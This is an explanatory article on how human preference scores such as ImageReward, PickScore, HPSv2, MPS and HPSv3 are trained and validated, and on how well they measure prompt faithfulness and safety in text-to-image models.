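# Human preference scores as measures of faithfulness and safety in generative models

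## Preference scores, faithfulness and safety in generative models

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. People often compare these models using preference scores, which are numbers that predict which of several pictures for the same prompt a person would choose. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", one model might return a handsome, well-lit cat with no horns, and another a plainer cat with both horns. If most people choose the handsome cat, an accurate preference score will be higher for that picture, even though it lacks the horns the prompt asked for.

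The prompt appears in the written guidance that Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) gave the people who ranked images for *Human Preference Score v2*. The actual pair of images was rougher. One was clean but showed elf ears instead of horns, and the other was blurred, with repeated parts and severe structural faults. The guidance puts the elf-eared cat first, under a rule that a better-looking image should rank above a badly distorted one even if the distorted one matches the prompt better. This is sensible enough as advice for ranking pictures, but it means that the rankings don't record which picture followed the prompt.

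A preference vote is one person's choice between two or more outputs made for the same prompt. A preference model is a neural network trained on many such votes to predict which output people will choose. A preference score is the number the model gives an output for a particular prompt. PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series are preference models for images.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an output contains what the prompt asked for: the objects, their attributes and number, the relations between them, and any requested text. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, define it as how accurately an image follows a user's prompt. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, use the word "alignment" for nearly the same thing. Visual appeal is how attractive an image looks, regardless of the prompt, so someone who never reads the prompt can still judge the two cats on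 it.

Safety concerns whether an output is fit to show. Xu and colleagues asked their annotators to judge "harmlessness", which covered toxic, illegal and biased content as well as anything that causes psychological discomfort. Another organisation might list different harms, so a safety figure needs a stated content policy and set of prompts. The unsafe rate is the share of outputs for those prompts that break the policy. Safety can conflict with faithfulness, since a model that draws exactly what a violent prompt describes is faithful and may well be unsafe. Xu and colleagues told annotators to rank the less toxic image higher in such cases, so their rankings also reflect a trade-off decided in advance.

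### From votes to scores

Researchers collect comparisons because people find it hard to share a grading scale. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give this reason for the design of their website, where visitors pick the better of two chatbot answers and never mark an answer out of ten. The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If output A has the score sA and output B has the score sB, then

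P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Suppose the hornless cat scores 1.5 and the horned cat 0.5. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73 people in 100 will choose the hornless cat. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 100 to both scores would not change it. A score of 1.5 on its own therefore does not mean that an image is good or meets any standard.

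During training, the network scores the two images in each vote, and the formula converts the scores into a probability for each choice. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make the person's actual choice more probable. For ImageReward, training minimises the average of −log σ(f(T, x) − f(T, y)), where T is the prompt, x the preferred image, y the rejected one, f the network's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

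Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every output has a fixed value, given its prompt. Each person adds their own bias to that value and picks the output with the higher total. If the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. The fixed value is a single number, so a vote for a picture raises its score whether the person picked it for its lighting or its horns, and the vote doesn't record the reason.

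Arena rankings, which are public rankings of models based on visitors' preference votes, use the same formula, with one rating per model instead of one score per picture. A visitor types a prompt, sees the outputs of two unnamed models and votes. Software then finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that a plain average of wins would ignore how strong the opponents were. Chatbot Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which gives recent games more weight. It switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023 because, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, most models do not change between games as chess players do, so the order of the games need not matter. The site still uses Bradley-Terry, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and its leaderboards now include one for text-to-image models.

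Converting Arena ratings into win rates requires checking which scale they use. Ban and colleagues report ratings of 1244 for Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview-2k and 1109 for recraft-v4, a gap of 135 points. On the chess scale, which Arena ratings resemble, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so the higher-rated model would be expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−135/400)) of the votes, or about 69%. However, a technical post by Arena describes the scale as the rating model's coefficients multiplied by 400, plus 1000. Taken literally, with the coefficients of the formula above, that would give 58%.

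The two uses differ in how much data supports each score. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with more than 1.7 million comparisons across 130 chatbots. A preference model has far fewer votes per output, often a single comparison, and its score for a new picture, which nobody has voted on, is a prediction from features the network has learned.

### The measures that came before

Before preference models appeared, researchers mostly judged image generators with three automatic measures. The Inception Score passes each generated image through Inception, a network that sorts photographs into object classes. The score is high when the network assigns each image firmly to one class while the whole set spreads over many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) takes features from the same network for a set of generated images and a set of real ones, fits a multivariate normal distribution to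 each set, and measures the distance between the two distributions, so lower is better. Only the third measure, CLIPScore, uses the prompt. It relies on CLIP, a network trained on images and their accompanying text from the internet, which turns both text and images into vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the image's.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, checked the Inception Score, FID and CLIP against choices that users of a Discord channel had made among images for the same prompt. The Inception Score was 16.27 for the chosen images and 16.23 for the rejected ones, a difference well within the margin of error. FID showed no significant difference either. CLIP picked the user's choice about 33% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing and 42.0% for human participants. The researchers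 suggest that the Inception Score and FID fall short partly because networks like Inception respond more to texture than to shape and so can miss a deformed limb. Such networks were also trained on photographs, so they are poorly suited to images such as oil portraits and cyborgs.

Xu and colleagues ranked six image models by hand on 100 user prompts and compared the result with the automatic rankings. The rank correlation was 0.09 for FID, 0.60 for CLIP and 1.00 for ImageReward. Six models is a small sample, and the researchers did the ranking themselves, following the same criteria as the annotators who labeled ImageReward's training data. They also computed FID on captions of everyday photographs, as was customary, rather than on the user prompts. On those captions ImageReward's correlation fell to 0.77, still far above FID's.

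Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) found in *Pick-a-Pic* that FID had a correlation of −0.900 with human rankings, compared with 0.917 for PickScore. FID ignores the prompt, so its correlation ought to be near zero. The researchers compared three models, each at three settings of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. They suggest, plausibly, that high guidance tends to produce vivid pictures, which people like but which look less like the ordinary photographs FID uses for reference. But because they varied guidance on purpose, the −0.900 probably depends heavily on which models and settings they compared, and FID may not do so badly elsewhere.

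The 2023 papers marked CLIPScore down for predicting users' votes poorly, but researchers had been using it to measure how well an image matches its prompt, and the papers' comparisons did not establish which score does that best. Wu, Sun and their co-authors report that CLIPScore is insensitive to an image's aesthetic qualities, which is arguably a virtue in a measure of faithfulness. When they trained CLIP further on users' choices to make the first HPS, its accuracy on those choices rose to 43.5%, but the resulting score put less weight on the direct match between image and prompt. This does not make CLIPScore a good measure of faithfulness, since, as Ban and colleagues note, CLIP's design limits how well it captures the way the parts of a prompt combine.

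### Predicting choices and measuring a property

A score can predict people's overall choices well and still be a poor measure of a single property that influences those choices. In a hypothetical vote on 100 pairs of images, both images in 80 pairs contain everything in the prompt, and people choose the better-looking one. In the other 20 pairs, the better-looking image omits something from the prompt. People still choose it in 10 of those pairs and choose the more faithful image in the other 10. A score based only on looks would match the vote in 90 pairs, but it would be higher for the less faithful image in all 20 pairs where faithfulness differs.

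A tool that cannot judge faithfulness can sometimes predict people's votes almost as well as another person can. *Human Preference Score v2* reports that the Aesthetic Score Predictor, an older tool that rates an image without seeing the prompt, matched people's choices in its test votes 76.8% of the time. CLIP, which does use the prompt, matched them 65.1% of the time, and one person agreed with another 78.1% of the time. The images came from generators of very uneven quality, which must have made looks unusually informative. On the votes that Kirstain and colleagues collected, an aesthetics predictor scored 56.8%, the same as random guessing under their way of counting ties. How well looks alone predict a vote evidently depends on who is voting and which images they are shown.

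Preference scores still depend on the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues had PickScore and an aesthetics predictor each pick the best of 100 images per prompt, and PickScore's pick had the higher CLIP text-match score in 90.5% of cases. They also found that PickScore often selects a prettier image than CLIP does, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt". This conflict is sharpest when a prompt asks for something conventionally unattractive. *Position* (2025), a paper on aesthetic alignment, reports that preference models do very poorly at picking the image that fits such prompts, in one case worse than chance, although the CLIP and BLIP networks from which several of them are derived can do it. The paper also acknowledges that the models do find pleasing images, as their makers claimed.

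A validation result applies only to what its labels measure. To validate a score against votes, an evaluator sets some votes aside and counts how often the image the voter chose gets the higher score. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman by this measure because it predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human annotators. The annotators were guessing what strangers would choose without having heard their ideas for the pictures. The comparison did not measure whether the pictures matched the prompts.

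To test whether a preference score measures faithfulness, an evaluator needs labels made without regard to how attractive the images are, such as whether a cat has the two horns the prompt asked for. The evaluator then checks whether the score is higher for the image with the horns. The informative pairs are those in which the less faithful image is more attractive, because a score that measures only attractiveness would also pass the test if the more faithful image were the more attractive one.

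For safety, reviewers mark each image against a written policy, and the evaluator checks whether images that break it receive lower scores than comparable images that do not. Votes are an especially weak substitute for this check because the people who collect them try to keep unsafe material out. Kirstain and colleagues filtered prompts using a list of unsuitable phrases and banned users who generated such content, and Wu, Hao and their co-authors also screened their prompts. Both groups report that some unsafe images got through, but a score can reach high accuracy on the remaining votes without anyone having deliberately tested how it rates such images.

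## Find out what a preference score was trained to predict

What a preference score predicts depends on who voted, on which prompts, and under which instructions. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 date from 2023. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) later introduced the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), which rates looks, detail and match with the prompt separately and also gives an overall score. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third score in the HPS series.

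The table below sets out the basic facts. Accuracy is the share of held-out votes that the score predicted correctly.

| Score | Source of prompts | Comparisons | Network | Accuracy on its own test votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | DiffusionDB | 136,892 | BLIP | 65.1% |
| PickScore | Visitors to the Pick-a-Pic website | 583,747 | CLIP-H | 70.5% |
| HPSv2 | DiffusionDB, rewritten by ChatGPT; photo captions | 798,090 | CLIP-H | 83.3% |
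| MPS | DiffusionDB, PromptHero, a designers' platform, GPT-4 | 918,315 | CLIP-H with cross-attention | 74.2% |
| HPSv3 | HPSv2's prompts, JourneyDB, photo captions, Midjourney users | 1.17 million | Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.9% |

### Prompts and votes

Xu and colleagues took ImageReward's prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people typed into an image generator. They picked 10,000 varied prompts and got usable annotations for 8,878. Prompts like these are full of jargon. Wu and colleagues, who made HPSv2, found that about 15% of DiffusionDB prompts name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% mention ArtStation, an art website. Wu's team had ChatGPT remove the style words and rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence. This made the prompts easier for annotators to follow, but it could also drop content. In one of the paper's examples, the user asked for a *Star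 Wars* portrait of Robert Redford, and the rewritten prompt doesn't mention Redford. HPSv2's training prompts are therefore tidier than what many users type.

PickScore's prompts came from people who were making pictures for themselves. Kirstain and colleagues built a website where visitors typed a prompt, chose between two images, and then saw the chosen image beside a new one. Some visitors stayed with one prompt for a long time, and 34.9% of the examples use a prompt that appears more than 50 times. The team gave those examples less weight in training.

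For MPS, Zhang and colleagues sorted their prompts into seven categories and found far more about characters than about food. They had GPT-4 write 14,332 extra prompts to balance the categories, so about two thirds of the food prompts come from a language model.

HPSv3's data include 57,759 photographs, which Ma and colleagues selected partly for their looks. A vision-language model wrote a caption for each photograph, and image generators then used the caption as a prompt. In a vote between the photograph and a generated image, the photograph is probably both more attractive and a closer match to its own caption, so the vote provides little evidence of whether people chose it for its looks or its faithfulness to the caption.

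The totals in the table also overstate how many separate decisions annotators made. In HPSv2's training set, each ranking is one annotator's ordering of four images, which gives six pairwise choices. The 645,090 training choices therefore come from 107,515 rankings. If an annotator skimmed the prompt for one ranking, all six of its choices were affected.

### Instructions to the annotators

Visitors to Pick-a-Pic chose the image they preferred or declared a tie, with no criteria to follow. They had written the prompt themselves, so they knew what they wanted, and a missing object might have mattered to them a great deal or not at all.

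ImageReward's annotators first rated each image from 1 to 7 for alignment, for fidelity and overall, and ticked boxes for problems such as distorted bodies, violence or sexual content. They then ranked the images, and they could not submit a ranking that contradicted their ratings. "Fidelity" here meant whether things looked real and well formed (for example, Spider-Man should have two legs), not whether the image matched the prompt. The top rating was for images that were beautiful and free of errors. Xu and colleagues told annotators that for most tasks "fidelity and harmlessness are more important than image-text alignment", except when an image clearly matched the prompt better and was only slightly worse in fidelity and harmlessness. Annotators could also skip a limited number of tasks that made them uncomfortable, such as those with gore or pornography, so the rankings may include few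 such images.

The instructions for HPSv2 put quality ahead of alignment, and not only when the more faithful image is badly distorted, as in the horned-cat example. If image A is ahead of image B in appeal and fidelity, "Image (A) should take precedence over Image (B)", even if B fits the prompt better. Annotators were to go by the prompt mainly when two images were about equally attractive. They may not have followed this rule in every vote. Wu and colleagues also encouraged personal preference, and they were willing to hire people who often disagreed with their quality checkers but could explain why.

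For MPS, three annotators scored each pair of images from 1 to 5 separately on aesthetics, detail, alignment and overall quality. Alignment covered quantities, attributes, positions, and anything missing or superfluous. For overall quality, annotators combined these aspects with their own taste, and Zhang and colleagues describe no order of priority.

HPSv3's annotators worked from much shorter instructions. They had to weigh fineness of detail, artistry, aesthetics and "text", which could mean either the prompt or lettering in the picture. The instructions also included the warning "do not only consider the text and image correlation". Elsewhere in the same paper, however, Ma and colleagues list prompt alignment first among three criteria. They also document two sample tasks, in which annotators took 9.6 and 5.7 seconds on average. That is enough time to see which picture looks better, but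 not to check a long prompt item by item.

Annotators for both ImageReward and MPS separately judged how well images matched their prompts, but only MPS was trained on those judgments.

### When appeal outweighs a missing detail

Suppose people weigh both appeal and faithfulness when choosing between images. Their choices depend on each image's choice utility, which equals its appeal plus 1.5 times the share of the prompt it satisfies. Image A has an appeal of 2.0 and satisfies 60% of the prompt. Image B has an appeal of only 1.0 but satisfies the whole prompt.

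A: 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 2.9

B: 1.0 + 1.5 × 1.0 = 2.5

The difference is 0.4, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), which means about 60% of people choose A. A perfect predictor of these votes must therefore score A higher by 0.4, even though A is the less faithful image.

On this pair, a tool that always picks A matches 60% of the votes, the most any tool can match. A perfect measure of faithfulness always picks B, so it matches only 40%. Anyone who chose between the two by vote accuracy would reject the faithfulness measure.

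The result depends on the weight of 1.5. B scores higher once the weight exceeds 2.5. At a weight of 3, A scores 3.8 and B scores 4.0, and about 55% of people choose B. Instructions like those for HPSv2 presumably lower the weight, but nobody can infer it from a single vote. Estimating it requires separate ratings of appeal and alignment for the same images, which the MPS dataset has.

The pair also shows what researchers can lose when they clean their data. Ma and colleagues screened HPSv3's annotators strictly. Twenty professional artists labeled 600 pairs, and each candidate had to agree with the reference answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair in the main dataset, and the researchers trained only on pairs with a confidence above 95%. This confidence is evidently not the simple share of votes, since one sample pair on which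 eight of nine people agreed has a confidence of 0.98.

Suppose a pair passes the filter if at least eight of nine people agree. If each person independently has a 60% chance of choosing image A, the pair passes only about 7% of the time. If that chance is 95%, it passes about 93% of the time. The filter removes careless votes, but it also removes most of the close calls, including those in which people are torn between a prettier picture and a more faithful one. More than half of HPSv3's 1.5 million training pairs did not go through this filter, because they came from older datasets and from Midjourney users' own choices.

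### Networks and training losses

PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP. Each converts the prompt and the image into vectors separately, and the score is the inner product of the two vectors times a constant. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another network trained on images and text, and uses cross-attention to combine features of the image with features of individual words. A small additional network then turns the result into a score.

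MPS adds cross-attention to CLIP and a mask that depends on the question. Each question has a list of words, such as "light", "color" and "clarity" for aesthetics or "quantity" and "position" for alignment. The mask blocks parts of the prompt that have little to do with these words, so the same image gets a different score for each question. HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model with about seven billion parameters.

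The training losses differ less than their names suggest. ImageReward uses the Bradley-Terry loss. PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual vote:

L = Σ pᵢ (log pᵢ − log p̂ᵢ), where p̂ᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, and p is (1, 0) if the person chose the first image. The second term of the sum is then zero, leaving −log p̂₁ = log(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), which, as Ma and colleagues point out, is the Bradley-Terry loss again. The formulas differ only for ties, where p is (0.5, 0.5) and the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

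HPSv3 changes the loss more substantially. The network outputs the mean and spread of a score distribution for each image, and the predicted probability is the Bradley-Terry formula averaged over the two images' distributions. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%, so a mislabeled pair distorts training less. Accuracy rose modestly, from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPSv3's own test votes and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's.

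Training on comparisons can also distort the size of the scores. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to score single images on a fixed scale, at first using a Bradley-Terry reward. The scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale because this reward keeps growing as the gap between two images' scores widens, even after the images are in the right order. The researchers fixed this with a reward that stops growing once the gap reaches a set margin. A large gap between two preference scores therefore need not mean that one image is much better.

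### How well the scores predict votes

Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare because the test votes differ so much. Ma and colleagues ran the same scores on four sets of votes (HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the datasets behind HPSv2 and HPSv3):

| Test votes | CLIP | Aesthetic Score Predictor | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | MPS | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.1% | 57.4% | 65.1% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 67.5% | 66.8% |
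| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8% | 56.8% | 61.1% | 70.5% | 63.8% | 63.1% | 72.8% |
| HPDv2 | 65.1% | 76.8% | 74.0% | 79.8% | 83.3% | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| HPDv3 | 48.6% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 65.3% | 64.3% | 76.9% |

Every preference model does better on HPDv2 than on any other set, even PickScore, which was not trained on HPDv2 votes. Many HPDv2 pairs are easy to judge. When annotators compared images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, they agreed with one another 93.1% of the time, and HPSv2 was right 98.8% of the time. For Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its close predecessor, version 1.4, those figures were 65.2% and 72.0%. ImageReward's accuracy on its own votes is 65.1%, well below HPSv2's 83.3%, but ImageReward's annotators agreed with one another only 65.3% of the time.

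Two of the headline figures need some caution. Wu and colleagues tuned HPSv2's training settings for accuracy on the same test set they report. This tends to inflate the result, although most of the settings they list scored within about half a point of the best. Pick-a-Pic's test set has only 500 votes, so sampling error alone is about two percentage points, and PickScore's 2.5-point lead over human annotators amounts to about a dozen votes. HPDv3's test set is much larger, with 14,400 judgments according to *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026).

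The votes a score is trained on seem to matter more than the network, at least on the older datasets. When Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3's network on Pick-a-Pic alone, it reached 70.6% on that dataset's test set, about the same as the much smaller PickScore. Trained on HPDv2 alone, it reached 82.3%, slightly below HPSv2. The larger network did help on the new data, where it scored 76.9% and CLIP with the same training scored 63.5%.

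Scores that predict overall choices about equally well can also differ greatly in what they capture. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of MPS without the mask, which gives an image the same score whatever the question. It predicted overall choices 74.1% of the time, against 74.2% for the full model. But removing the mask lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 58.8% on the detail question and from 83.9% to 73.0% on alignment. Plain CLIP, with no training on votes, predicted alignment choices 82.7% of the time, against 70.9% for PickScore. The figures for the first HPS and HPSv2 in this comparison are nearly identical on all four questions, which is odd for two different models and may be a mistake, so neither set is a good basis for a conclusion.

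Scores are better at ranking whole generators than at judging single pairs of images, because averaging over many images cancels out errors on individual pairs. Ma and colleagues report rank correlations with human rankings of 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.81 for PickScore. But the Aesthetic Score Predictor, which does not use the prompt, reached 0.76, almost the same as ImageReward's 0.77. A score can therefore correlate highly with human rankings without taking the prompt into account.

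### Vision-language judges

A vision-language judge is a vision-language model that answers questions about images or compares them. It can predict votes without special training. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests both these judges and trained preference models. It has four tasks, including text-to-image generation, each with 1,000 pairs labeled by experts. The outputs come from 23 models and agents, many of them far more capable than the generators used for the 2023 datasets.

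Hu and colleagues found that, across the four tasks, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts 75% to 80% of the time, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% to 75%, and the older but widely used GPT-4o 59%. Humans scored above 90%, much higher than the agreement between annotators in the older datasets, probably because Hu's team kept only pairs on which experts strongly agreed. This dataset also leaves out close calls, so accuracy on ordinary votes may well be lower.

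Later judges have agreed with the experts somewhat more often. *MJ1* (2026) describes a judge, trained from a fairly small open model, that reached 77.0% across all four tasks and scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro. On the text-to-image pairs alone, *RubricRM* (2026) reports 70.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even strong judges have still disagreed with the experts on about a quarter of the pairs.

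A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on whether it compares images side by side or scores them separately. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was right on 70.8% of the text-to-image pairs when it saw both images together. When it scored each image separately, its accuracy fell to 36.6%, or 62.1% by a second count that probably treats ties more leniently. On HPSv3's data, the same judge reached 65.6% with side-by-side comparison, while HPSv3 scored 76.9% on its own test votes, though the two samples may not be identical. A general judge can predict experts' choices well and still fail to capture the preferences of a particular group of annotators.

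Judges also follow written instructions. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reprints the prompt for the text-to-image judge, which is told to compare outputs on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to give marks from 1 to 6. Creativity and accuracy can conflict, as appeal and alignment can for human annotators. Bai and colleagues had their judge first write yes/no checks for each image on prompt alignment, visual quality and aesthetics, then merge the answers into one mark. An evaluator who cares about faithfulness would do better to use the alignment answers than the merged mark.

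### Questions to ask before using a score

Most of the answers are in the paper that introduced the score, though often in an appendix.

- What did the annotators read before they voted? The original wording matters more than the summary in the main text. Look for any rule about what to do when the better-looking image is the less faithful one.
- Do the training prompts resemble the ones the generator will receive? Wu and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their prompts neglect logos and graphic design.
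- Which generators produced the training images? HPSv2 learned from 2022-era models, and Ma and colleagues found that it gave identical scores to three newer generators that HPSv3 could tell apart.
- How many people judged each pair, and what did the researchers do with ties and disputed pairs?
- How often do people agree with one another on the test votes, and did the researchers also use those votes for tuning?
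- How well does an aesthetics predictor do on the same votes? If it comes close, high accuracy is weak evidence that the score makes use of the prompt.
- Has anyone tested the score against separate labels for faithfulness and for unsafe content?

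## Test whether the score follows the prompt

An evaluator can test whether a preference score follows the prompt by collecting human labels for faithfulness and measuring how closely the score tracks them. Another test is to keep the prompt the same, change something in the output that the prompt doesn't mention, such as how attractive a face is, and measure how much the score changes. A pure measure of faithfulness would track the labels and would not change with the attractiveness of the face.

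These checks are still needed when a preference model is trained on more votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a preference model trained on about 5 million vote pairs from Arena, covering more than 100 image generators. Its developers write that it captures overall preference but "does not explicitly monitor the prompt adherence". They pair it with two separate scores, one for whether the image includes what the prompt requested and one for whether it leaves out unwanted additions.

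### Correlation with faithfulness labels

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) ran the first test on 2,400 images from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with eight types of prompts and human scores for the images. Six older systems, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, generated the images. The researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between each of 12 automatic metrics and the human scores. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

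Five of the metrics are question-based: a vision model looks at the image and answers questions based on the prompt. The last column of the table gives the best result among these five for each type. This slightly overstates their performance, because an evaluator would not know in advance which metric to pick.

| Type of prompt | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | PickScore | First HPS | ImageReward | Best question-based metric |
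|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.77 (DA Score) |
| Shape | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.46 (DA Score) |
| Texture | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.71 (DA Score) |
| Position in 2D | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.53 (VQAScore) |
| Position in 3D | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.43 (DSG) |
| Other relations | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 (VQAScore) |
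| Counting | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.53 (TIFA) |
| Complex prompts | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.64 (VQAScore) |

The question-based metrics clearly lead on color, two-dimensional position and complex prompts. ImageReward does slightly better than all five of them on shape and texture, as does the first HPS on "other relations", such as a man holding a guitar. Many of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. If the images are divided evenly among the prompt types, each type has 300, and a correlation measured on 300 images has a standard error of roughly 0.05. TIFA's lead over ImageReward on counting is therefore inconclusive, but DA Score's lead on color is too large to dismiss this way.

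The preference scores differ from one another as much as they differ from the question-based metrics. Averaged over the eight types, the correlation is 0.51 for ImageReward, close to VQAScore's 0.53, but only 0.30 for PickScore, which is below CLIPScore's 0.34. PickScore beats CLIPScore only on counting. A general claim that preference scores correlate well with faithfulness would therefore mislead an evaluator who uses PickScore.

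The Aesthetic Score, which ignores the prompt, works as a control. Its correlation never exceeds 0.20, so visual appeal alone, at least as this tool measures it, cannot explain ImageReward's results. ImageReward must be measuring something about the match between image and prompt. However, all six systems build on early versions of Stable Diffusion, and their images probably vary less in appeal than those from a mix of current generators. A score that does well on this test could still rank a beautiful image that departs from the prompt above a plain one that follows it.

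The method may also understate how well preference scores measure faithfulness. A preference model learns from pairs of images made for the same prompt, so its training doesn't make scores for different prompts comparable. If the faithful and unfaithful images for one prompt score 21 and 20, and those for another score 19 and 18, the order is right within both prompts, but the first prompt's unfaithful image outranks the second's faithful one. Kasaei and colleagues appear to rank all the images of a type together, which would count this as an error. Ranking the images for each prompt separately and averaging the results would avoid the problem.

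The researchers also fitted a linear regression that predicts the human scores from all 12 metrics. PickScore's coefficient was 2.47 for color and −2.80 for position in 3D. Little can be concluded from these coefficients, because the metrics overlap heavily and a metric with a narrow range needs a large coefficient to have any effect. Question-based metrics often give values close to 1, so they distinguish poorly between good images, while CLIPScore and the first HPS cluster in the middle of their ranges.

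### One image, two prompts

With generated images, it is hard to be sure that looks did not affect the score. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring one image with two captions, one right and one wrong, and counting how often the right caption scores higher. Because the image is the same both times, its looks can't explain the difference in score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

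The older scores did well when the wrong caption added an object or attribute that was not in the image. ImageReward was right on 96.1% of these pairs and PickScore on 81.6%. They failed when the captions differed in where things were. On WhatsUp, which has captions such as "A is above B", ImageReward was right 52.0% of the time, PickScore 50.6% and HPSv2 50.0%. All three also scored below 57% on Winoground, where both captions mention the same things in different arrangements. Plain CLIP had the same weaknesses, with 48.9% on WhatsUp, so training on votes probably did not cause them, though it also did not fix them.

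HPSv3 did much better, with 85.9% on WhatsUp and 66.9% on Winoground. But a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 97.0% and 83.4% when Su and colleagues asked it whether the picture was a good image of the caption. They conclude that training on votes erodes a model's ability to check an image against its prompt. The comparison is imperfect because they treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting network, while Ma and colleagues, who made HPSv3, name the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B. However, when Su's team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's votes, its accuracy on the caption tests also fell. Changing fewer of the network's weights helped only slightly, and averaging the weights from before and after training did not help.

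Changing the training data did help. The researchers added 37,444 pairs, each matching one image with a right and a wrong caption, to 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageReward's dataset. The resulting model predicted ImageReward's test votes 66.3% of the time, about as well as HPSv3, and did far better on the caption tests than the other scores trained on preferences. A model can evidently learn both to predict votes and to check captions if its training data cover both tasks.

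A preference model could in principle rank images correctly for every prompt and still do badly on Su's test. Let r(x, c) be the score of image x for prompt c. Ordinary training depends only on score differences within one prompt, so it doesn't fix an amount h(c) added to every score for prompt c. Su's test compares r(x, c₁) with r(x, c₂), where h(c₁) and h(c₂) don't cancel. A result near 50% is therefore a good reason to test further with pairs of images, such as a cup above a plate and a cup below it, scored for the same prompt.

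### Prompts that ask for an unattractive picture

*Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Position* paper on aesthetic alignment, uses prompts that put looks and faithfulness in conflict. The researchers took 300 captions of everyday photographs and picked two to four visual faults for each, such as poor lighting, blur or ugly colors. A language model then combined each caption and its faults into a new prompt. Ten image generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the new prompt, and the researchers scored both pictures against the new prompt. If the second picture has the requested faults, a score that follows the prompt should be higher for that picture than for the first.

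The paper shows several pairs in which HPSv3 scored the conventional picture higher, although the other one fitted the prompt better.

To get overall rates, the researchers had a large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, choose which picture in each pair fit the prompt better. They checked its choices against those of 18 people who labeled 40 examples between them, and the two matched 92.3% of the time, excluding ties. The table shows how often each score was higher for the picture the model chose. The last column gives the AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates the two possible answers, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

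| Score | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.71 |
| First HPS | 83.5% | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.71 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.58 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.39 |

Guo and colleagues call the preference models' performance very poor. That is fair for HPSv3 and HPSv2.1 (a later release of HPSv2), but harsh for PickScore, which agreed with the judge about as often as GPT-5-Chat did (85.3%). Plain CLIP and BLIP did better than every preference model, so the prompts were not simply too complicated for networks of that size.

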